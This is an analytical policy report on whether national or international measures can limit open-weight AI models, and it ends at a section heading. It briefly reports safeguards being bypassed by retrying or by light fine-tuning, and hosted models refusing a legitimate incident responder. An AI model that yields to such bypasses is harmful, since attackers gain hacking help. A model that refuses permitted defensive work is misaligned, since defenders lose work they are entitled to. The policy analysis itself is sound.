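# Limiting the release of open-weight AI models: international agreement and national measures compared

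## Why one country may be unable to limit open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A language model produces text by running its input through billions of these numbers, and finding good values for them takes most of the money and chips needed to develop a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power (compute, for short) can run the model, train it further, and give copies to others. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own or its partners' servers, and users send requests to those servers. Most frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, are closed. In 2026, as models became good at breaking into computer systems, officials in Washington began to discuss limits on open-weight models of similar ability. Limiting them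 is difficult because a developer in one country can publish weights that people in every country can download.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Although this difference matters to researchers who want to rebuild a model from scratch, it matters little for limiting releases, because the weights are enough to run a model and retrain it.

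Publishing a model's weights is permanent because copies are easy to keep. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users, fix holes in its safeguards (the training or filters that make a model refuse harmful requests), or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this to copies that others have already downloaded. Users can often undo refusal training by training the model a little more, though they may not need to. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking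 tasks at first but complied after the testers tried again a few times.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of another Chinese model between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The testers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison is hardly neutral, but AISI's experience with DeepSeek is consistent with their results.

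Chinese companies currently publish the strongest open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models as of 3 December 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models of different dates on a common scale. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was released two days before the comparison date and scored 323.

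### Four meanings of "limiting"

Much of the argument over limiting open models is hard to follow because "limiting" can refer to at least four different aims, and a measure can achieve one while failing at the others.

A government that wants to stop anyone from training models above a certain level can ban such training on its own territory. Abroad, it can only withhold what training requires, especially advanced chips. A government may instead aim only to stop publication, letting developers train models and sell access to them but requiring them to keep the weights private. It can impose this rule on companies under its jurisdiction, but it has no direct control over others.

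A country can prohibit domestic use by barring companies, public agencies or cloud providers from running a given model, including one made abroad. Such a rule works on people who obey the law and have a business to lose, but inspectors will have trouble finding a copy on a private server, and a criminal in another country has no reason to care about the rule.

Finally, a government may settle for delay. It can require developers to check a model for dangerous capabilities before making the weights or the service available (pre-release testing), or to release the model in stages. Delay comes in degrees, so it is more useful to ask who had to wait, how long, and what everyone else could do in the meantime than simply whether it worked.

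### Lambert's case for a global agreement

In *6 months to live for open models*, Nathan Lambert (2026), a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a short case against national limits. He published it on 12 July 2026, amid rumours of a White House order on open models. Open models had been following closed ones at a steady distance, so Lambert predicted that an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos was only months away and would most likely come from a Chinese developer. Mythos was the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had prompted international warnings that spring. Lambert expected the US government to respond by banning, or indefinitely delaying, any open model well above the level of GPT-5.5 or Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

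If the United States limited open-weight models and China did not, the weights would still be on public servers. A criminal could download them as easily as before, which in Lambert's words "negates the safety potential". American firms that build products on open models would comply and lose the use of them, while developers elsewhere would continue as before. Lambert concludes that only a global agreement on managing AI risks could limit open models, and that the world is not close to one.

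He also argues that delays without such an agreement would make the arrival of new models in the United States messier and less predictable. He compares this to the release of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6, which a few companies received first. If American officials held up an open model that a foreign developer had already published, law-abiding users would have to wait, as they did for GPT-5.6, but attackers would have the model from the first day.

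The forecast soon came true. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues had judged that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities like those Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Lambert agrees that it crossed the threshold.

Lambert's conclusion is stronger than his reasons support, however. They show that a ceiling requires the consent of every state with a developer able to publish models at the level in question. Today there may be few such states, far fewer than "global" suggests. His reasons also apply much less to delay than to a permanent ceiling, since a rule that fails to stop a model's release may still delay it. Lambert says in passing that China is very sensitive to risk and that Z.ai faces pressures of its own as a listed company. If so, China might restrain its developers for its own reasons, without a treaty. Lambert writes as an advocate, and his essay is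 partly a call to build a coalition against a ban.

Earlier that year, Lambert had argued in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that if the United States banned open models above some threshold of training compute, another state would eventually fill the gap by training and publishing such models, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving one to the public on a large scale. These models would then enter the American market with less oversight than before. Lambert doesn't estimate how long the replacement would take. A substitute (another model good enough for what its user wants to do) has to come from a developer with the money to make it, and in the same essay he expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties, perhaps before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later.

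### One publisher is enough

Keeping dangerous weights out of circulation is a weakest-link public good, a type the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1983. Everyone enjoys only as much of such a good as the smallest contributor provides. Hirshleifer's example was a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, however high the others are. Similarly, one developer can supply dangerous weights to the whole world even if all the others hold back.

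Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026, but the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public since 4 November. If the US government had forbidden Amazon to publish, the ban would not have delayed access to that level of capability, as measured by Raschka's index, for anyone willing to use a Chinese model. Restraint by Chinese developers would have had more effect. If all of them had withheld their weights, the best open model on 3 December would probably have been Ergo. A closed model had reached Ergo's level 177 days earlier, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro's level. On this measure, the Chinese releases put users of open-weight models about three months closer to the best closed models.

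Whether a developer has reason to hold back also depends on what it expects its rivals to do. If it expects a rival to publish anyway, holding back loses it customers and makes nobody safer. If it expects all its rivals to hold back, its own decision determines whether a model is published. If every developer would prefer that none of them publish, they lack assurance about each other, which an agreement with verification (a means of checking that the parties comply) could supply. Assurance would not be enough for a developer that would rather publish regardless of what the others do. It would need a penalty or a payment.

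A harmful model can be released even if no developer is reckless. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper and named it the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do good. If each acts on their own estimate, the most optimistic member decides for the group, and in a larger group that member's estimate is likely to be further off. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of eight developers has an independent 10% chance of thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With five developers it is still 41%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement before acting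 alone, but one country's law cannot impose this on another country's companies. The same mechanism can do good when publication would be beneficial and most developers are too timid, because only one of them needs to publish.

An invented example shows how much a country might gain by restricting only its own developers. Suppose eight developers can publish a model at some dangerous level, and each does so independently at a constant rate of 0.25 a year. Their combined rate is 8 × 0.25 = 2 a year, so the mean wait until someone publishes is 1/2 of a year, or 6 months. If one country stops the three developers on its territory from publishing, the combined rate falls to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 a year and the mean wait rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8 years, or 9.6 months. The restriction adds 3.6 months to the mean wait, and the chance that someone publishes within a year, which is 1 − e^(−rate), falls only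 from 86% to 71%.

| Developers still free to publish | Combined yearly rate | Mean wait | Chance of publication within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.00 | 6 months | 86% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 9.6 months | 71% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 24 months | 39% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 48 months | 22% |
| 0 | 0 | no publication | 0% |

Coverage pays off late. Binding the first three developers adds 3.6 months to the wait, and binding the seventh adds two years.

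Real developers do not decide independently, which can make a national limit more or less effective. If the five unbound developers all answer to one government, a single order could stop them together, so two governments would be enough to reach the bottom row of the table. A serious accident might also make several companies cautious at once. A ban on three developers, however, leaves customers looking for a supplier, and the other five may publish sooner to win them. Or they may publish less, because they no longer have open rivals to match and can charge for access instead. Distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, also links developers. The five would have less to learn from if the three bound developers stopped offering their models altogether, but they could keep copying if the three withheld only the weights and still sold access.

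It is also unrealistic to assume that the rates are constant and equal. Developers cannot publish a model before they are able to train it, so the rate starts at zero and rises as training gets cheaper. Rates also differ between developers, and a country whose three developers never intended to publish gains nothing by forbidding them to.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar measured capability. It roughly indicates how long a new ability stays behind closed developers' safeguards if governments do not intervene. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag for cyber capability at four to seven months. It had previously found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

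AISI gave open and closed models the same tasks to find which closed model each open one matched. These included 70 short tasks in fields such as reverse engineering and cryptography, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that required an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released that February, which gives the lower figure of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

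The upper figure comes from simulated break-ins, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the cyber frontier. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, so AISI's headline range describes only the best open model at the time.

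AISI trusts its break-in results less than its short-task results because it had few break-in tests and because a model that gets stuck may lack either hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they are probably slightly more capable than the results show. It also warned that it could not predict from the July results whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

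AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and the Kimi weights from November, so open-weight models still lagged the frontier by roughly as long as before. But the frontier had advanced so far in the meantime that anyone could now get much more capable attack tools.

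Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reached a similar figure in October using a different measure. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 on the cyber version of Epoch's capability index and found that the best closed models had reached the same score six to seven months earlier. This is the top of AISI's range, but for a newer model. Four to seven months seems a fair working estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capability.

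Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are less consistent for general capability. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026, which would mean open models catch up more slowly in hacking than in other areas. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, found the reverse for GLM-5.2. The model's overall ability was like that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber ability was like that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Raschka puts the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64 days on the day its weights came out.

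Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that drew on 17 benchmarks, put the lag at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, and Interconnects notes that Chinese open-weight developers pay somewhat more attention to benchmark scores than their American rivals. A short lag on a well-known benchmark is therefore weak evidence that an open model can do the same work as a closed one.

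These figures come from a period when open-weight developers could study and learn from the closed models they were trying to match, so none of them is a forecast of what a ban would achieve. They also count from a closed model's release, though its developer may have had the model for some time before that.

### Benefits and harms

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can use it without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their work, and keep using the same version even if the supplier changes or discontinues it. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires the weights.

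Industry has made a broader case for open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, likens them to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The letter adds that being closed does not in itself make a model safe, because outsiders can breach or misuse it and may be unable to see when it fails. This is a reasonable point about closed models, but it does not address the concern that nobody can recall an open model after its release.

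Open models are also cheap, which helps attackers as much as anyone else. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long run at a simulated break-in cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell illicit access to models over the internet (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This is the best official evidence so far that attackers use open-weight models in practice. It does not show how much of the rise is due to them, because the NCSC also named the resellers, whose trade a limit on open weights would not affect.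 The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

Commentators disagree about how much worse things could get. Lambert argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admits to being nervous about it. Clem Delangue, who heads the model-sharing company Hugging Face, maintains that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*,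 he points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

If Papadatos is right, a few months' warning would help the hospital a good deal, provided that someone uses the time. In April, Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public and gave it to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But a flaw remains on users' computers until they receive the fix. In research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used the public security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users had received those fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

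## A model of who is delayed when weights are withheld

A few months' warning helps a hospital only if potential attackers have to wait too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically models this problem for a developer that has trained an AI model useful for both attack and defence and must decide how to release it. Withholding the AI model delays only those who have no other way to get a comparable one. If attackers find other ways faster than defenders do, the restriction delays defenders more.

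### Three groups and four release policies

Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can get around a restriction by stealing the weights, distilling the model through its paid service, buying access from an intermediary or using a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic adversaries have few resources, and their number grows as tools become cheaper and easier to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software. They often lack the workarounds available to a well-funded attacker.

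Commey compares four policies:

- **Controlled access:** people use the model only through the developer's servers or with its permission.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders have the model before the public does, and the developer publishes the weights at the end of the window.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with safeguards on by default.
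- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards or none.

Sophisticated adversaries can remove default safeguards, so this model assumes the safeguards do not stop them. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the protection defenders would otherwise get by 13%. The 62% figure may be too high for current open models, given that AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by trying again.

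While the developer restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant rate, λ, so its chance of finding one in the next month doesn't depend on how long it has been looking. The mean wait is 1/λ. At the baseline, the adversaries' rate (λ_S) is 0.95 a year and the defenders' rate (λ_D) is 0.70, so the mean waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, its overall rate is the sum of the rates for each route, just as the eight developers' rates were added in the earlier example.

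What counts as a substitute depends on the task. An AI model that can find flaws in software may be unable to carry out a whole break-in or reconstruct one afterwards. Adversaries might be faster than defenders because they value access more or are better at evading controls. However, Commey chose the baseline rates for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

### How much access a restriction takes away

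To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to later years. The discount rate, ρ, is 0.35, so access a year from now counts about 70% as much as access today.

Suppose a group finds a substitute at time T and keeps it. Its discounted access is the integral of e^(−ρt) from T onwards, which is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Since T is random, the next step is to average over it. With a constant rate λ, the chance density of finding a substitute at time t is λe^(−λt), and the average of e^(−ρT) is the integral of λe^(−λt) × e^(−ρt), or λ/(λ + ρ). Expected access under restriction is therefore

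A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

At the baseline, the formula gives 0.95 / (0.35 × 1.30) ≈ 2.09 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 / (0.35 × 1.05) ≈ 1.90 for defenders. The result increases with λ, so whichever group finds substitutes faster has more access under restriction.

If the developer published the weights at once and everyone could use them immediately, each group's access would be 1/ρ, or about 2.86. Subtracting A gives the access lost to the restriction, 1/(λ + ρ).

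| Group | Rate per year | Access under restriction | Access lost to restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.90 | 0.95 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | close to 0 | close to 0 | up to 2.86 |

The table measures only time. Defenders lose more of it than sophisticated adversaries do when weights are withheld, which seems to favour publishing, but a year of attacks may do more damage than a year of better defence prevents. Publishing also adds 0.77 to sophisticated adversaries' access time, and it adds the most for opportunistic attackers, who may have no other way to get access. No one can take back published weights if the decision proves wrong.

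Commey uses a second formula to show how easily the result can reverse, so that release helps adversaries more than defenders. Release raises a group's expected capability at a given date by q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the AI model is to the group and e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would still have had no substitute. Suppose adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but the AI model is five times as useful to them. After one year, release has added 0.68 to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'. Adversaries might also be slower than defenders to find substitutes. If their rate is 0.2, the defenders' is 1.5, and the AI model is equally useful to both, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability after one year.

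In a simplified version where harm is proportional to capability, there can be a single rate, λ_S, at which adversaries find a substitute and above which publishing is better than control. The threshold depends on θ, the net harm of publishing if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with access from the first day. A restriction leaves adversaries with a share λ_S/(λ_S + ρ) of full access. Publishing and control are equally good when this share equals θ, which gives a threshold rate of ρθ/(1 − θ). For θ = 0.6 this is 0.525 a year, so publishing is better if adversaries wait less than about 23 months on average. For θ = 0.8 they would have to wait less than about 9 months. If opportunistic misuse or permanent losses raise θ to 1 or above, control is better however fast adversaries are. If the benefits of publishing make θ zero or negative, publishing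 is always better.

The table assumes that nobody else has published comparable weights, so opportunistic attackers have no substitute. A country acting alone can't count on that. Suppose, for illustration, that comparable foreign weights appear at a constant rate of 2 a year (a mean wait of six months) and that everyone can use them. Opportunistic attackers then lose only 1/(2 + 0.35) = 0.43 to the restriction instead of 2.86. Adding the same rate to the other groups' baselines reduces their losses to 0.30 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.33 for defenders, so the restriction makes little difference to any group.

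A rule against using the foreign weights would worsen this result. Defenders who obey it would still lose 0.95, while attackers who ignore it would lose 0.30 or 0.43. This supports a more exact version of Lambert's complaint about national limits, that the damage to defenders comes mainly from forbidding them to use weights that attackers can already download.

### The defender-first window

Giving defenders the AI model first is meant to avoid this problem, but the model protects nobody until defenders use it to fix something. Commey counts a window as a success if a representative defender deploys protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the weights become public. Deployment happens at constant rate μ, and the window lasts for time τ.

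The chance density of deployment at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that the adversary still has no substitute by then is e^(−λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the length of the window gives

P = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that the defender would win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that either side wins before the window closes.

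In this example, the window lasts half a year, the deployment rate is the baseline 2.5 a year (a mean of 4.8 months), and the adversary waits six months on average, so λ_S = 2. The first factor is 2.5/4.5 = 0.56 and the second is 1 − e^(−2.25) = 0.89. Multiplying them shows that the window succeeds about half the time. Six months is within AISI's range for the open-weight lag, though a particular attacker may take more or less time.

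Commey also gives an example of a nearly empty window. It lasts a year, but defenders take two years on average to deploy and adversaries need only three months to find a substitute. The chance of success is 0.11, and an endless window would raise it only to 1/9 (about 0.111). The other rows of the table use the same formula for other cases.

| Mean time to deploy protection | Mean adversary wait | Window | Chance of success |
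|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.50 |
| 4.8 months | 6 months | 12 months | 0.55 |
| 2.4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 6 months | 6 months | 0.14 |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 0.11 |

Doubling the half-year window adds five percentage points, while doubling the speed of deployment adds nineteen. Commey therefore recommends tying a window to milestones, such as tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise deploy them, because the length of a window does not measure protection.

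Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders, offers some evidence on how fast deployment is in practice. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project had about 50 partners. Anthropic had also scanned open-source software itself and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes those not yet patched. The slow steps were the ones done by people: confirming a flaw, reporting it, and designing and releasing a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

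By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities in open-source software and knew of patches for 629, or 12%, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. Not every report calls for a patch. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

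These counts don't give a deployment rate, because many of the reports were recent. If the reports had been open for three months on average, which is a guess, 12% patched would imply a rate of about 0.5 a year, the same as in the last two rows of the table and a fifth of Commey's baseline. The rate for genuine flaws would be higher, since some reports were mistaken, but protection takes longer than patching because users still have to install the patches.

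Organisations that fix their own code are much quicker. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and that users of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a model already on general sale. A defender-first window may therefore work well for a large software company but badly for the volunteer projects whose code that company also uses. Help with patching would probably benefit those projects more than a few extra months.

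### What the comparison of policies found

To rank the four policies, Commey calculates a single welfare figure for each:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I.

b is the yearly flow of benefits such as privacy, local control and competition between suppliers. H is the yearly flow of harm, which includes opportunistic misuse and rises more than proportionally with adversaries' capability lead over defenders. I is a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. The units are arbitrary, so only the order of the results and the gaps between them are meaningful.

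| Policy | Yearly benefit | One-time cost | Welfare at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | 0.17, then 0.34 | 0.38, on publication | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.34 | 0.38 | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.08 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 0.40 | 0.52 | −1.955 |

The defender-first window wins narrowly. Its best length is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. Much of the result comes from the inputs in the table, which assume that safeguarded open weights start with more than four times the yearly benefit of controlled access.

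Commey then repeated the comparison at 2,048 points, each a different combination of thirteen inputs, spread evenly over ranges on either side of the baseline. Safeguarded open weights came out best most often, at 43.6% of the points. The defender-first window followed with 31.3%, ahead of controlled access (18.3%) and release with minimal restrictions (6.8%). At 118 of the 642 points that the window won, its lead was less than 0.01.

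Whether controlled access came out best depended more on opportunistic misuse and benefits than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries, the paper's theme. It came out best at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell from 31.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for benefits to 6.5% in the highest, and from 25.3% in the slowest quarter for adversary speed to 12.9% in the fastest.

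Safeguarded release did best in 43.6% of the possible combinations of inputs within the ranges Commey chose. That share is not the probability that it is the right policy, because nothing shows that the real values are equally likely to lie anywhere in those ranges. With narrower ranges, controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones, it did best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%, and the share for minimally restricted weights rose from 0.5% to 10.6%. Each of the four policies did best somewhere in every set of ranges, so the exercise rules none of them out. The discount rate, the number of defenders each policy reaches, and the order of benefits among the three policies that end in publication stayed fixed throughout.

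The treatment of opportunistic attackers matters most for a national limit. Controlled access, while it lasts, keeps their misuse at 4% of its level under minimally restricted release. That is plausible if no comparable weights are public anywhere. If a foreign developer publishes comparable weights, they can use those, and the welfare figure for controlled access is too high. The constant rates also leave out common shocks such as a foreign release, which ends the wait for many adversaries and defenders on the same day.

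A developer's own choice is also a poor guide to the best policy. The developer may restrict access too much, because controlled access brings in subscription income and usage data whether or not it makes anyone safer. It may also publish weights too readily, because publishing can attract users or undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse.

### Six quantities nobody has measured

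Commey lists what someone would have to know to apply the model to an actual release:

1. how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different kinds of defenders take to get one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long it takes to get from access to tested and deployed protection, and how much this varies;
4. how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
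5. how much extra defensive work comes from wider participation, and how the cost of turning capability into protection compares with the cost of turning it into attacks;
6. how often a provider's controls block legitimate defensive work, how long an exception takes, and whether sensitive material can stay with the defender meanwhile.

The Glasswing counts begin to measure the third, for one kind of software. The open-weight lag does not measure the first, because a thief may have a closed model's weights before any open-weight equivalent exists, and a small criminal group may need months to use weights that are already public. The fourth is the most important gap for a government considering a limit, because it concerns the attackers whom a restriction delays most.

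### From announcement to usable access

A model's release date can be ambiguous. Commey separates four events: the announcement of the model, the start of hosted access, the publication of the weights, and the point at which a given user can run them. Five releases show how far apart in time these events can be.

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and released it in stages, starting with smaller versions and publishing the largest 264 days after the announcement. Meta's Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all came with weights on the day they were announced. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and opened hosted access on 16 July 2026, then published the weights eleven days later. Commey picked these cases to show different patterns, so they can't be used to estimate how common each pattern is.

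Some users still had to wait after the weights were published. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. A well-funded company can arrange that, but a small hospital is unlikely to. By contrast, the smaller version of gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek published six smaller models alongside R1. A user who can't run the largest version of a model may have to wait for a smaller one, or for a company to run the largest one for them.

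This last stage can decide which policy is better. In a further test at the baseline, Commey let both groups receive the weights on the same day but gave them different delays, of up to nine months, before they could use them. Immediate safeguarded release did better than the defender-first window only when defenders put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Attackers would put them to use first if they could rent chips by the hour while defenders had to wait for a budget to be approved.

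### When hosted models refuse defenders

Defenders who rely on hosted models can also be blocked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company's staff investigated a breach of its systems. They first tried frontier models that were available to them only through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in the company's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys it referred to, inside the company.

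Hugging Face did not name the services, but Fortune (2026) reported that the team had first tried a model from one of the leading American AI companies. The episode suits Hugging Face's interests, since its business is distributing open models, but the company said that the refusals were not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready to run on their own equipment before they need one.

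The incident is one case of the sixth unmeasured quantity. It shows that such refusals happen, but not how often, or how much longer the work would have taken without GLM-5.2. It also doesn't show that the fallback has to be public. Commey suggests that a provider could place a model on a vetted organisation's own machines without publishing the weights, or offer an emergency mode for identified responders, with logging and later review.

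Anthropic has tried something similar with hosted access. By May, it was letting vetted security professionals work without some safeguards. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes the October expansion, which has three tiers. The lowest covers defensive work, including incident response. The second adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. The third has the fewest safeguards and is limited to a few organisations that test safety systems.

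In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cyber tasks, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users in the lowest tier of vetted access, and none for those in the middle tier. At the middle tier the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. These figures don't show how often the safeguards would block a genuine investigation at the lowest tier, but a responder who needed the model for work resembling those tasks would want to have applied for the middle tier before the breach. Vetted users also have to share attack data with the provider, which defenders can avoid by running a model on their own machines.

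## The 2025 US export rule on weights and its exclusion for published models

The first US export control on model weights applied only to closed models. The Biden administration's Commerce Department issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before any company had to comply.

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations on the cross-border movement of "goods, services, technology, information, and money". For most commercial technology, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and decides who gets a licence to export them. Most of the Diffusion Rule concerned advanced AI chips, but it also added one entry for weights, 4E091, to the list.

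### What needed a licence

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (single steps of arithmetic). The count included the original training and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data), but not data collection. For a simple network, the framework gave the total as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training data, because running each piece of data through the network takes two operations per weight and correcting the weights afterwards takes four. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words), would need 6 × 5×10¹¹ × 3×10¹³ = 9×10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold.

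The rule counted training operations more strictly for distilled models. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. A small model distilled from a large closed one could therefore need a licence even though its own training took little computation.

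Exporters needed a licence to send weights above the threshold to any country, and BIS would normally refuse one if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners. The list included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of western Europe, but not Poland, Switzerland or India. Companies from the listed places needed no licence if they met security conditions. They could also store the weights in most other countries, but not in China or others under a US arms embargo.

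Under the entry, a foreign company that trained a model above the threshold on chips subject to US export rules would also have needed American permission to send the weights to another country. The rule added no restriction on hosted access, so people anywhere could still use a closed model through its developer's servers, while the weights were meant to stay in places the US government trusted. This suited the Biden administration's aim, stated in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

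### Why the drafters left out published weights

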